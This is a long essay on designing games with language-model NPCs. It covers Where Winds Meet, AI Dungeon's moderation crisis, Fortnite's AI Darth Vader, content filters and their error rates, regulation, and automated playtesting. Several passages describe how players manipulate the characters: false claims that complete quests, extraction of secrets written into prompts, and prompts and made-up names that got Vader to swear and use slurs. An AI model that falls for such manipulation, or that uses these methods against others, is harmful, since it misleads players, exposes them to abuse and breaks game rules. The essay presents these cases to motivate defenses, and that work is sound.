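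AllThings.How's *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners* explains that each of these characters has a hidden condition, and that the game checks whether the conversation has met it. Zhao Dali, a guard who expects never to find a wife, has to come away with some hope. Li Laizuo, an officer obsessed with his own vision, has to agree to carry out orders that conflict with it. The check largely ignores how the player brings this about. A second article on the same site, *Where Winds Meet’s AI NPCs Are Already Being Pushed*, suggests that length and intensity count for more. It describes a player who rose several friendship ranks while telling Zhao a long, cruel, invented story about a child they had together. Both explanations are guesses from watching the game, and the developer, Everstone Studio, may have built something different.

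The check worked badly when a quest concerned something outside the conversation. Notebookcheck describes a player who completed a quest for Lie Buxi, a character searching for her two brothers, merely by claiming that they had turned up. She accepted this and thanked the player. In another case, a player gained reputation by promising food to a hungry family, without handing any over. PCGamesN reports that characters who had asked players to find a missing item, or to come back with more experience, could be just as easy to satisfy.

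Some of these cases were ordinary role-play rather than jailbreaks. A model playing a role is supposed to continue the story its partner offers, and Lie Buxi's model did. The mistake was to treat the player's story as a record of what had happened in the game. Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) reports that players suspect the model is less capable than ChatGPT and therefore easier to fool. A stronger model would probably reject more absurd claims, but it still couldn't determine whether the brothers had arrived unless the game supplied that fact.

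The same check also failed honest players. According to AllThings.How's guide, some characters kept exchanging polite farewells without ending the chat, which blocked the reward, and others would not move towards their condition whatever the player tried. The player could restart the conversation with the character's memory of it cleared. This helped players who were stuck, but it also let players whose lies had failed try again without penalty.

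None of these reports gives the number of players who used the tricks, but many people had the chance to find one. MeinMMO's *Developers of Where Winds Meet face the players’ questions* (2025) reports that 9 million people tried the game in its first two weeks. If one in a thousand of them looked for weaknesses, there were 9,000 testers. Before launch, there may have been hardly any outside the studio. The critic who wrote Wccftech's *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game’s Best Feature* (2025) could get only scripted lines from these characters during the review period.

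Players who returned after a few days found some characters harder to distract, with boatmen discussing only boats and drunks only wine. AllThings.How takes this as a sign that Everstone had tightened the limits, but quotes no announcement. MeinMMO's summary of the developers' Q&A video that December covers translation, crashes and the mobile version, but not the chat characters. Limiting a boatman to the subject of boats wouldn't stop players from getting rewards through false claims, since a player could still claim to have mended his boat.

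The damage was small because little was at stake. GamingBolt's *What’s the Deal With Where Winds Meet’s NPC Chatbots?* (2025) points out that these characters don't replace the major characters or carry the main story. A typical gift adds one point to a skill such as Musicality. But the gains are permanent and the gifts arrive week after week, so a player who has tricked a great many characters into friendship does get ahead. A weekly cap on gifts from all friends combined would limit this advantage without changing any conversations.

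### What the shopkeeper may decide

At the market stall, the code that checks each sale already enforces the stock and the lowest price, so a player cannot buy a rope for 2 coins, whatever they convince the shopkeeper of. The code should also keep the record of who has paid for what.

The price floor fails if the code calculates the shopkeeper's 10% discount from the latest offer rather than the list price of 8 coins. A player who haggles five times then gets the rope for 8 × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 coins. Each discount obeys the rule, but together they take the price below the intended floor, much like the steps that led from a stolen loaf to a dead shopkeeper.

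Designers should also assume that every player will get the full discount, because somebody will work out how and tell the others. Suppose another merchant buys rope at 7.5 coins. Ten ropes cost 72 coins after the discount and sell for 75, so players can make 3 coins a trip for as long as the stall restocks. The designer has to set the floor at a price that won't damage the economy even if everyone pays it.

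The game can settle disputes about past events by checking its records. If a player insists that they paid for a rope this morning and never received it, the model may well treat the claim as plausible, but the code moves the coins and the rope in a single step, so a player can't pay without receiving the rope. The game should also record promises. When the shopkeeper offers a customer a discount on the next rope, the model should call a function that stores the customer's name, the size of the discount and its limit of one use. If the customer later claims a larger discount, the game will apply only the stored one.

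The same division would have helped Lie Buxi. The code can check whether her brothers are standing near her if they exist in the game's world. If they exist only in her dialogue, players can't find them, and the quest is really about comforting her. The designer should write the hint and set the reward to match.

Some studios might prefer to use a second language model as a referee. *CriticaLLM* (2026), a system that runs tabletop role-playing sessions, uses one model to narrate and another, the judge, to validate what players submit. Its designers were concerned that one player's rule-breaking would damage the game's coherence and the other players' experience. A judge is useful for questions that code can't answer, such as whether a speech was comforting. But it reads the player's text, so a player may be able to manipulate it too. It should therefore answer only a narrow question and have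 no control over prices or items.

### Secrets the character doesn't have yet

A character can leak secrets written into its prompt. In *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets*, Shiomi, Lian and colleagues (2025) counted leaks in 3 of 30 attempts on one character that ran on a small local model. If every attempt had that one-in-ten chance, a player who made ten attempts would succeed about 65 per cent of the time.

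The reliable defence is to leave the secret out of the prompt until the player has earned it. Suppose the shopkeeper saw the tanner's son steal from the baker, and will admit it only to someone who brings her the torn sleeve he left behind. Until the sleeve is in the player's bag, the game sends the model a prompt that doesn't mention the tanner's son, so the player can't talk the model into revealing his name. Once the player has the sleeve, the game adds the name to that player's conversations only. Leaving the secret out matters even more with a local model, because the prompt is then on the player's own computer.

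The drawback is that a model that hasn't been given a character's secret can't hint at it or lie about it well. If a player asks where the shopkeeper was that night, the model will make something up, which may contradict what the game later reveals. A writer can prevent this by putting a cover story in the early prompt, which might say that she was at the stall until dark, dislikes questions about the theft and changes the subject. She then behaves like someone with something to hide, and the most a determined player can extract is the cover story.

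### Claims about other players

If the shopkeeper has a private memory for each player, one player's claim that the north road is closed stays in that player's conversations. The memory should also label the claim as unverified. Before the shopkeeper repeats it to anyone else, the game can check it against the world state, which records whether the road is open.

The game has no record to check some other claims against, such as a complaint that the baker is rude. The shopkeeper could repeat these as gossip and name the source, as long as nothing in the game depends on them. Requiring several players to agree before a claim becomes public helps less than it seems to, because the players Bartle called killers can get friends to back a false claim.

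A designer can let an accusation draw a guard's attention without letting it decide who gets punished. If a player reports a theft, the guard may walk over and look, but he arrests someone only if the game's record shows that they took the item. A false report can therefore do no more than waste his time.

Characters with long memories raise the same problem on a larger scale. PlayGround.ru's *Where Winds Meet уходит в дворцовые интриги* reports on an expansion to Where Winds Meet with more than 3,000 characters, each able to remember what a player has done. The article doesn't say whether any of them are chat characters. Memories of a player's actions come from the world state and are hard to fake. But if characters also remember what players claim to have done, any lie they accept will stay in their memory.

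### Whether talking still matters

One objection is that conversation becomes pointless if code sets the price, controls who gets the key and checks the quest, because the player may as well click on a menu. Some studios want conversation to be central to the game. Fortune (2024) describes *Retail Mage*, which is set in a magic shop and uses AI for its dialogue and for what players can do with the objects there. Michael Yichao, a cofounder of its studio, wants a world that can "meet players at their creativity".

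The objection is right about games that put everything in code, but few outcomes need that much protection. Talk can safely decide something if the game can undo it or if it affects only the player who is talking. In the market town, the division might look like this:

| What the player wants | What talk can decide | What the game's code holds |
|---|---|---|
| A friendlier shopkeeper | Her tone, gossip and greeting | Nothing |
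| Cheaper rope | Any price down to the floor | The floor, the stock and the payment |
| To cheer up a lonely guard | Whether he cheers up | A small reward that he gives once |
| To pass the gate after dark | Whether the guard opens it | The closing of the gate behind the player |
| A reward for finding lost brothers | The wording of the thanks | Whether the brothers are there |
| The key to the gate | Nothing | The key, until the quest releases it |

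*Where Winds Meet* got the third row roughly right. Comforting Zhao Dali is a conversational task, so a player who invents a secret admirer for him has arguably completed it. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* found that some fans enjoyed talking to the characters, at least when trying to role-play in earnest. AllThings.How adds that almost any friendly conversation on the right subject eventually earned the same friendship, so players gained little by lying. Mian and colleagues also cite a study in which the best balance between written and open dialogue depended on the type of player.

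For riskier requests, the game can let a good argument improve the player's odds without guaranteeing success. Suppose the player tells the guard a story to get through the gate at night. The code rolls a 20-sided die, adds the player's persuasion skill of 4, and opens the gate on a total of 15 or more, which happens half the time. The model rates the story and can add up to 3 to the total, which raises the chance to as much as 65 per cent. A player who gets the full bonus with a false story gains only 15 percentage points. The game must also limit the player to one attempt a night, because five attempts at even odds would produce at least one success about 97 per cent of the time.

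Keeping the facts in code also lets a player's lie have consequences. If the guard knows only what the player tells him, he can never find out that it was false. If the game keeps a record of the town's officials, the guard can let in a player who claims to be the tax inspector at midnight, check the name in the morning, and be waiting at the gate when the player comes back.

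## Protecting players from what characters say and do

A guard character who never gives up his key can still insult a child who is playing. Checks on stock, prices and locks protect the game, but a studio needs different checks to protect players.

A single reply can cause harm. A character may swear at a player, repeat a slur or turn the conversation sexual. It may also give dangerous advice that people can follow outside the game. For example, a player might ask a shopkeeper how to make lamp oil burn hotter, then try the answer in a kitchen. These harms are more serious if the player is a child.

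Other harms can't be found by checking a character's lines one at a time. A lonely player can come to depend on a character over months of friendly conversations, even if each one is harmless. A studio that records players' speech may leak it. A character may use a copy of an actor's voice to say things the actor never agreed to say.

A studio can leave intimate gestures out of the action library so that no character picks one by mistake. Speech is generated rather than picked from a library, so the studio has to check it while people play.

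### The checks around one reply

Suppose a ten-year-old asks the guard which berries in the woods are safe to eat. Before she types anything, the game's age settings can switch off open conversation or restrict the guard to pre-written lines, but they depend on the age somebody entered. The persona prompt may also limit the guard to certain topics, such as the gate and the town.

A *moderation filter* is a separate check that blocks or rewrites what players send or what characters say. It is often another trained network that scores each message for sexual content, violence and so on, and the game blocks the message if a score passes a threshold. An input filter lets the girl's question through because nothing is wrong with it.

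The model then generates the reply. Its supplier has trained it to decline some requests, but it is playing a guard in a fantasy town who would know about berries, so it recommends the red ones. An output filter checks the reply before the player receives it. This check matters most because it applies however the reply was produced. But "the red ones are sweet" also looks harmless unless the filter receives the question and the child's age too.

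Checking the reply takes time too. In the earlier example of a spoken exchange, streaming let the guard start speaking a quarter of a second into generating a 40-token reply. If the filter needs all 40 tokens, the player waits another three quarters of a second. The game can check one sentence at a time instead, but the guard may then have already spoken the first half of a reply when the filter blocks the second half.

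When the filter blocks a reply, a second model can rewrite it, which makes the player wait longer, or the game can use a prewritten fallback line, such as the guard saying that he is here to watch the gate. That line would be a terrible answer to a player who has just told him they want to die, so for such messages the game should step out of the fiction and show the player where to find help.

Players can report some of what the other checks miss, but only after somebody has heard it. A moderator needs some record of the conversation to judge a report, which is a problem if the studio has promised not to keep one.

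### What a good filter gets wrong

If 0.1 per cent of the 50 million daily exchanges in the earlier cost estimate were harmful, there would be 50,000 harmful exchanges a day. A filter that caught 99 per cent of them would miss 500. If it also wrongly blocked 0.5 per cent of the other 49.95 million, it would stop 249,750 harmless exchanges. About five out of six blocks would then be mistakes, even though the filter classified more than 99 per cent of all exchanges correctly.

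The first row of the table shows this filter, and the others show invented alternatives:

| Filter | Harmful exchanges missed per day | Harmless exchanges blocked per day | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | 500 | 249,750 | 83% |
| Stricter: catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 2% | 50 | 999,000 | 95% |
| Looser: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 2,500 | 49,950 | 51% |
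| First filter, then a slower check that releases 90% of the harmless blocks and 2% of the harmful ones | 1,490 | 24,975 | 34% |

The slower check spares most innocent players but lets almost three times as much harm through. The best row depends on what the filter is meant to catch. For example, a studio might accept the second row for sexual content involving children and the third for swearing.

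It also depends on what happens to the player after a block. Someone who has 50 exchanges in an evening has a 22 per cent chance of at least one wrong block, which is tolerable if the guard shrugs and the player rephrases. But over 30 such evenings, a player gets 7.5 wrong blocks on average, so a rule that banned people after one block would ban nearly everybody. A rule that required three blocks in one evening would still ban about 2,000 innocent players a day out of a million if the mistakes fell evenly, though in practice they fall on people who like certain kinds of story.

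### *AI Dungeon*, 2021

*AI Dungeon* is a text adventure in which a language model continues whatever story the player begins. In early 2021 its developer, Latitude, learned that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI, then its only supplier of language models, prohibited such content. According to Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company chose to write its own filters in a very short time rather than adopt OpenAI's, which ruled out the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games.

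The new filter blocked a lot of harmless text. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the filter flagged just after the player used a swear word. In another of that player's stories, the game would not let a mother hug her children goodbye before work. TechSpot (2021) gives the example of a player turning on an "8-year-old laptop". The filter seems to have reacted to words about children's ages and families regardless of what the sentences meant. It also missed some content it should have blocked. An average error rate doesn't show how unevenly such mistakes affect players, since the player with the mother story couldn't play it at all.

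The second complaint was about privacy. Latitude's staff read stories that the filter had flagged, and if a flag looked correct, they might also read that player's other stories. Nick Walton, the company's chief executive, told Vice that this happened in very few cases. At about the same time, a security researcher reported a flaw that exposed everything players had typed, and estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit. One player had been using the game to deal with having been sexually abused as a child, and for them the review was like learning that there had been a hidden camera in their bedroom all along.

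Latitude had also let the filter ban players automatically. It banned some by mistake and others over sentences that the model had written. Players then discovered unsafe material in the text Latitude had used for fine-tuning. The company removed it and trained a new model, but found that OpenAI's underlying model contained such material too. Latitude has an interest in sharing the blame with OpenAI, but it admits that it should have screened its own data better. Utah Business reported that the game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 after Latitude introduced the filter. Latitude ended the manual review in August 2021 and later apologised.

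Its later design makes a wrong block less disruptive for the player. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* explains that the game generates several replies to each message and, if the filter rejects one, shows another. If each reply had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked, all three in a set of three would be blocked about once in eight million exchanges. The real rate must be higher, because all the replies continue the same story, and whatever triggered the filter in one is likely to appear in the others. Generating three replies also takes roughly three times as many tokens as generating one.

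Private stories no longer lead to flags or bans, and nobody at Latitude reads them. Published stories must follow community rules. A program gives each published scenario an age rating, and the author can ask a person to review the rating. The drawback is that Latitude will not notice if a player's private stories suggest that a real child is in danger.

### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to *Fortnite*, an online shooter popular with children. Members of a team that recruited him could take turns speaking to him. According to Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies and a model from ElevenLabs produced his voice. The voice imitated James Earl Jones, who had played Vader in the films and had died the year before.

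An Epic representative told Game File that the company's team had written system instructions and filters to prevent harmful replies (*AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*). Someone who looked through the game's AI code found bans on sexual and romantic language, politics, negative talk about bodies and several other subjects. Players under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent if that was higher, needed a parent's permission.

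Players got round these limits almost at once. In a clip described by Kotaku, the streamer Loserfruit asked Vader what a certain food was and put two swear words in the question. He answered, "Freaking, fucking, such vulgarity does not become you," breaking the rule by repeating the words he was objecting to. Other clips went further, and PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) lists offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people. After one of them, *Fortnite*'s official account explained that Vader had been replying to a prompt about carcinogens, a health topic that a limit on topics would probably not have caught.

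Some players used made-up names. Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Fortnite players are abusing AI Darth Vader* gives the example of "Dixie Normus", which looks like an ordinary name in writing but becomes a crude joke when Vader says it aloud. A filter that checks only the text will miss it. To catch such jokes, a studio could convert the reply into a list of sounds and check that too.

Epic said in a statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* that it had released a fix for the swearing within 30 minutes. That was quick, but clips still had time to spread. Epic also had a penalty in keeping with the character. If a player kept trying to make Vader break his rules, Vader would leave the squad and that player couldn't recruit him again. This stops one player from provoking him repeatedly, but it does less for teammates who have already heard the slur.

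*Where Winds Meet* had less serious problems with similar technology. Players pushed its characters into distressing and obscene role-play, but PC Gamer's writer had yet to see one of them use a slur. Clips of these characters were also less newsworthy because none of them spoke in a dead actor's voice.

Epic handled recordings more cautiously than Latitude had. The Walt Disney Company, which owns the character, said that Epic processed players' speech to generate replies but did not store the audio or transcripts. According to *Fortnite*'s published questions and answers, as summarised in *Fortnite players can speak with Darth Vader*, Epic could see a transcript of Vader's side of the conversation when a player reported him. A moderator would see the offensive reply but probably not the question that led to it, which makes it harder to find and correct the cause.

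### The performer's voice

Jones's family supported the project, saying he had wanted fans of all ages to go on experiencing the character. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, complained on behalf of other performers, who had earned a living by imitating Vader in earlier video games. It did not dispute the family's right to license Jones's voice. On 19 May 2025 it filed a charge with the US National Labor Relations Board against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that employs the game's actors. The union alleged that the company had replaced union members' work with AI without giving notice or bargaining over the terms.

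SAG-AFTRA was then in a long dispute with the major game companies over AI. Its members approved a new contract that July, with 95 per cent in favour. The contract covers Llama Productions, according to TRT World's *Can AI replace humans behind your favorite game characters?* Observador's *Greve contra indústria de videojogos dos EUA termina após quase um ano* (2025) sets out the main terms. A company needs a performer's written consent to make a digital replica. It must count the time spent making the replica as paid working time, and must report how it used the replica and what it owes. A performer's consent remains valid after their death unless they limited it.

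Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike. A character whose every line is new could then go silent until the strike ends, so a studio needs recorded lines to fall back on.

It is unclear whether the union withdrew the Vader charge. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) repeats social media claims dated 31 July that it had, but notes that neither side had confirmed them. The NLRB's docket, *Llama Productions LLC* (2025), lists the case as open, but its only entry is the charge itself, so it doesn't settle the question.

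### What the rules require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

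The law exempts a bot that is a feature of a video game only if its replies are limited to the game and it "cannot" discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated topics. A persona prompt makes such talk unlikely but not impossible, so a studio that relies on the exemption also needs filters, and may still have to argue about occasional failures. A guard who falls outside the exemption isn't automatically a companion, since he may remember nothing between sessions. A shopkeeper who has known a player for months is closer to the definition.

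China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. That definition might include a character players befriend over weeks, but probably not a guard who only opens gates. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and a human to take over if a user talks about suicide.

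Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It is obvious with a shopkeeper in a single-player game, but less so with a teammate who talks over voice chat in an online shooter, where every other voice belongs to a person. A studio should therefore label that teammate clearly.

The American children's privacy law, COPPA, generally requires a parent's consent before an online service for children collects personal information, including voice recordings, from anyone under 13. The law makes an exception for a recording that the company uses only to answer the child's request and then deletes immediately. But the exception probably wouldn't cover a studio whose shopkeeper character asks children for their names and where they live.

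Shops and platforms add their own conditions. Valve, which runs the PC game shop Steam, requires developers to disclose content that AI generates during play and to describe the safeguards that stop it from being illegal. Players can report illegal content that gets past these safeguards. When Valve introduced these rules in January 2024, it did not allow adult sexual content generated during play. Safeguards against illegal content can still let a character abuse players verbally, because most insults are legal.

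In April 2026, Epic introduced Conversations, an experimental feature that lets people who build their own *Fortnite* levels add AI characters, according to Carcasole in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. *Fortnite developers can make AI characters now* (Peters, 2026) warns people in its headline not to try to date the characters. A limit on romance reduces both sexual content and players' attachment to the characters, but Epic has to enforce it across persona prompts written by many different creators.

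Age ratings are a poor fit for generated speech. Bodies such as the ESRB in North America and PEGI in Europe rely largely on what a publisher declares and shows them. A publisher can submit every scripted line, but not the lines a model has yet to generate. Mian and colleagues list compliance with content ratings as one of six barriers to commercial use. The ESRB already warns buyers that it does not rate what players say to each other online, but a character's insults come from the publisher's own software, so the publisher can't easily treat them as player chat. If it instead asks for a rating based on the worst thing a character might say, a gentle farming game could get the same rating as a war game.

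### Attachment

Filters do little to prevent attachment, because the lines that build it are friendly. Players grew attached to game characters long before language models. For *Exploring Emotional Attachment to Game Characters* (2019), Bopp, Müller and colleagues surveyed 213 players and found seven forms of attachment, from enjoying control of a powerful hero to concern for a character the player saw as a close friend. Writers had scripted those characters, and the researchers asked about the nature of the attachment, not about harm.

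Evidence of possible harm comes from general chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

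Neither finding is easy to apply to the market's shopkeeper. Players may be less likely to become dependent on her than on a companion that is available for anything at any hour, because she has a stall to run, talks about a narrow range of subjects, and is not their only reason to visit the town. But games are good at bringing people back. A player who returns to a friend in *Where Winds Meet* every week may care about the character, the weekly gift or both. To separate these motives, researchers would have to give some players generated conversation and others prewritten lines in the same game, keep the rewards equal, and follow both groups for months.

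The line between games and companions isn't firm. One *AI Dungeon* player told Vice that he had first used Replika, a companion chatbot, as an outlet for his emotions and later moved to the game to explore fantasies that his wife did not share. His account is one example of people using games this way and doesn't show how common it is.

Until there is better evidence, a studio can at least avoid designs that exploit attachment. The shopkeeper can greet returning players warmly, but she shouldn't beg them to stay when they log off, or grow cold until they buy her something in the game's shop.

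### Room for dark themes

Games with scripted dialogue deal with war, addiction, abuse and suicide, and some of the best are mainly about these subjects. Strict limits on generated speech would keep characters from discussing any of them. The exemption in SB 243 adds to the pressure to avoid such subjects, because a character who can talk about mental health doesn't qualify for it. A studio could still include that character by meeting the duties for companion chatbots, but many studios will prefer to drop the subject.

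The case for strictness is that nobody reviews a model's dialogue before the player sees it. A writer can work on a scene about suicide for weeks, show it to people who know the subject and submit it for an age rating, but a model generates a new version for each player. If one version in a thousand is cruel or encourages suicide, a large game will produce many of them every day, and some will reach players in distress.

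The players who talked to Vice about *AI Dungeon* make the best case against blanket filters. One, who had been abused, valued being able to pause or edit a scene at will, which a scripted scene rarely allows. A filter that blocks every mention of abuse takes that control away from the people it is supposed to protect.

Latitude responded by giving players one setting for what the AI may generate and another for what they see of other people's stories. The first defaults to "Safe" and the second to "Teen", so players see explicit material only if they choose to. This suits a private game for adults, but it would not have helped in *Fortnite*, where teammates of different ages hear the same Vader and the strictest setting in the squad has to apply to everyone.

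The shopkeeper in the market town might have lost a son to the war. A writer could script the scene in which she tells the player about him, and the studio could review it as usual. In open conversation afterwards, she could use facts from the script to answer questions about what he was like. If the player asks how he died, she could repeat the written account. If the player starts talking about someone they have lost, the game could pause and offer help outside the story.

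## Testing characters and judging whether players believe in them

The written scene about the shopkeeper's son needs only one review, but the open conversation that follows has no fixed text to review. If players might raise 30 topics in 20 phrasings each, and the shopkeeper might be in any of 50 combinations of mood, stock and memory, the game can send the model 30,000 different prompts, and the model can answer each in many ways.

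A prompt that passes once may also fail the next time. Suppose a question about the war leads to a cruel answer one time in 100. A tester who asks it once will almost certainly miss the cruel answer. Asking 50 times gives about a 40 per cent chance of seeing it, and a 95 per cent chance takes about 300 attempts. Mian and colleagues list quality assurance among five engineering problems that none of their 42 studies solved.

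### A test plan for the guard

Testers can sample what the character does instead of reading every line. They start by listing what must never happen. For the guard, the list might include losing the key, striking an unarmed person and insulting a player.

The game's code controls the key and the spear, so a programmer can test those two rules without the language model. If an item can leave the guard's hands in four ways and the quest has 12 stages, 48 tests cover every combination. Nobody needs to repeat them until the code changes. Insults come from the model, so only repeated trials can show how often they occur.

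Next, the testers choose situations. Most should be ordinary, such as a traveller asking for directions, and each kind should appear about as often as it will when people play the game. Others should be hostile, such as a player who spends ten minutes trying to make the guard swear. Some conversations should run for a hundred turns, since a character may not contradict itself until late in the conversation. The studio also has to repeat the tests in every language it sells the game in. Mian and colleagues point out that even leading models work noticeably worse outside English.

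The studio runs each situation through the game many times and scores the transcripts in three ways. Ordinary code checks facts, such as whether the price a shopkeeper quotes matches the sale. A second language model, the judge, rates qualities such as whether a guard was rude. People read the transcripts the judge flags, and they also read a random sample of those it passes to find problems it missed.

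The studio repeats all this after every change to the prompt, the model or the game, and adds each failure that players report to the list of situations. A lower score can be due to chance. If a studio tracks 200 situations and investigates any difference that chance would produce one time in 20, it will investigate about ten even when the change had no effect.

### What a clean test run proves

If the guard insults players at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no insult in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. After *n* tests without an insult, the studio can therefore rule out a rate above about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, but not a lower rate.

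The last column applies this to the imagined game with 50 million exchanges a day:

| Clean tests | Highest rate still plausible | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 500,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 500 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 50 |

The true rate may be far lower, but even three million clean tests leave room for 50 insults a day.

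At the prices in the earlier cost estimate, three million exchanges cost about $960 to generate, but reading them at five seconds each would take a person more than 4,000 hours. The judge therefore has to do most of the reading, and its mistakes weaken the result. If it detects only half of the insults, three million tests with none detected rule out only rates above two in a million. A single real failure also raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the studio then changes the prompt to fix it, strictly speaking the count starts again from zero, because the earlier tests were of a different guard.

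The formula also assumes that the tests resemble what players do, but players don't behave like a random sample. Suppose one odd phrase always makes the guard swear, and players would use it by accident once in ten million exchanges. Three million random tests have a 74 per cent chance of missing it. After release, about five players a day say it by accident, and one of them posts a clip. If 100,000 people try the phrase that evening, the failure rate rises to one in 500, although the guard hasn't changed.

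Paying people to attack the character before release helps, but a few dozen attackers can't match a large audience that shares its discoveries. PC Gamer quoted a *Where Winds Meet* player who convinced a character that he was going to be a father, which a test plan based on ordinary conversations would probably not have covered.

### Software that plays the game

Developers can also look for faults by having software play the game. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes how Electronic Arts used rewards to train agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in its ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Players have good reason to exploit any weakness in that character. The agents used the same actions as a person with a controller and acted only on every fifth frame, so that a human player could repeat their tricks.

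When the researchers trained 20 agents separately, each settled on one of two shots. They therefore changed the reward after each agent so that the next one earned nothing for a goal scored with the same type of shot from within two metres of the earlier agent's usual position. Thirty rounds took 48 hours on one computer and produced 19 different ways to score.

In the first run, six of the agents' strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The researchers were using an outdated version of the game that still had these exploits. The result shows that the agents can find the kind of weakness that testers find. The researchers don't say how many exploits the testers knew of in total, so we can't tell what share the agents found. The agents also learned to score without shooting. The researchers' program missed these goals at first because it recorded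 only shots.

This method can't separate an exploit from good play, since designers want some shots to work. It also can't confirm that an exploit has been fixed. A second run may miss the exploit by chance, and an agent from the first run may fail because of any small change in the goalkeeper, so a person still has to retry the exploit by hand.

Other trained agents try to visit as much of a game as possible. To find bugs, they also need an *oracle*, a test that detects when something has gone wrong. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes Wuji, a 2019 system with four oracles that its developers derived from 1,349 real bugs. In its evaluation, Wuji found three new bugs that the games' developers confirmed. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (2025) used two cooperating agents to cover game levels more fully, but left detecting erratic behaviour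 to future work. An agent like that could walk past a guard stuck in a wall and count the street as covered without reporting a bug.

Language models can roughly judge whether a quest is working correctly by comparing its instructions with what happens in the game. In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried a tester called TITAN on 20 tasks in two commercial online role-playing games. It completed 95 per cent of the tasks and found 15 bugs, four of them previously unknown. The best of the other automatic methods completed 82 per cent and found nine bugs. Eight game-testing operations now use TITAN.

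TITAN guides the model by recommending about five sensible actions at each step and reducing details such as health to high, medium or low. This probably makes TITAN worse at finding faults that depend on an exact number or a pointless action. A list of sensible actions would tend to leave out the experiments of Bartle's explorer with the bag of uranium.

### Forty-eight planted faults

The most detailed recent figures come from the studio Riot Games. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) built a tester called Buddy from ordinary language models. Buddy played an unpublished role-playing game, so no model could have learned the solutions from the internet. The researchers prepared 48 sets of quests, each with a clean version and one containing a planted fault. The faults included a quest item that the player could destroy, an item that turned up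 0.5 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, and a plot twist revealed too early in the quest log.

| Model playing the game | Planted faults found, out of 48 | Other real faults found | Share of reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 3 | 8.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 10 | 2.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 11 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 10 | 10.7% |

A developer can take most of these reports seriously. But the best two models each missed 17 of the 48 faults, so a quest may still have faults even if the agent reports none. The totals don't show which kinds of fault the agents missed, or how often they never reached the fault. The comparison between models is also uneven, because Astra and Argon had 45 minutes for each trial and the other two had 30. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the reports, with access to the game's code and the list of planted faults. It was also one of the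 four testers, so it was judging its own reports as well as those of the other models.

Buddy is cheap enough to run often. In a separate trial where the player's character couldn't be hurt and won every fight instantly, Buddy finished the whole game in 12 of 14 attempts. The typical cost ranged from about $0.50 to $13.60, depending on the model. In one attempt, Buddy got stuck between a cart and a rock because of a fault in the game's navigation data, and the same kind of fault can trap NPCs. Maniar and Banatt also changed Buddy's style of play through its instructions. When told to seek heroic conquest, Buddy fought the Goblin King, but when told to avoid unneeded conflict, it ended the game through diplomacy.

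A language model can turn the record of a successful attempt into a fixed test that runs without further model calls. One such test replays the whole game in 7.6 minutes. Early versions of these tests failed when they relied on the recorded positions of NPCs that had since moved. If characters choose where to go, the test has to search for them each time it runs.

Buddy still leaves much of the testing to people. It acts mainly through commands such as "talk to this NPC", so it can miss a button that doesn't work. Because it also picks what to say from numbered options, the study doesn't show whether such an agent would notice if a guard with AI-generated dialogue claimed that a shut gate was open. A studio could have one model play a traveller and talk to the guard, but the studio would still need to check the guard's words against the state of the game world.

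### Releasing the guard to a few players first

Since no test covers everything players will try, a studio can treat the release as another stage of testing. It might give the generated guard to 1 per cent of its million daily players and leave everyone else with a scripted one. Those 10,000 players produce 500,000 exchanges a day. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 exchanges will appear about five times on the first day, instead of 500 times in a full release. A fault that occurs once in ten million exchanges will take 20 days to appear on average, so a first week without faults doesn't rule out rare ones.

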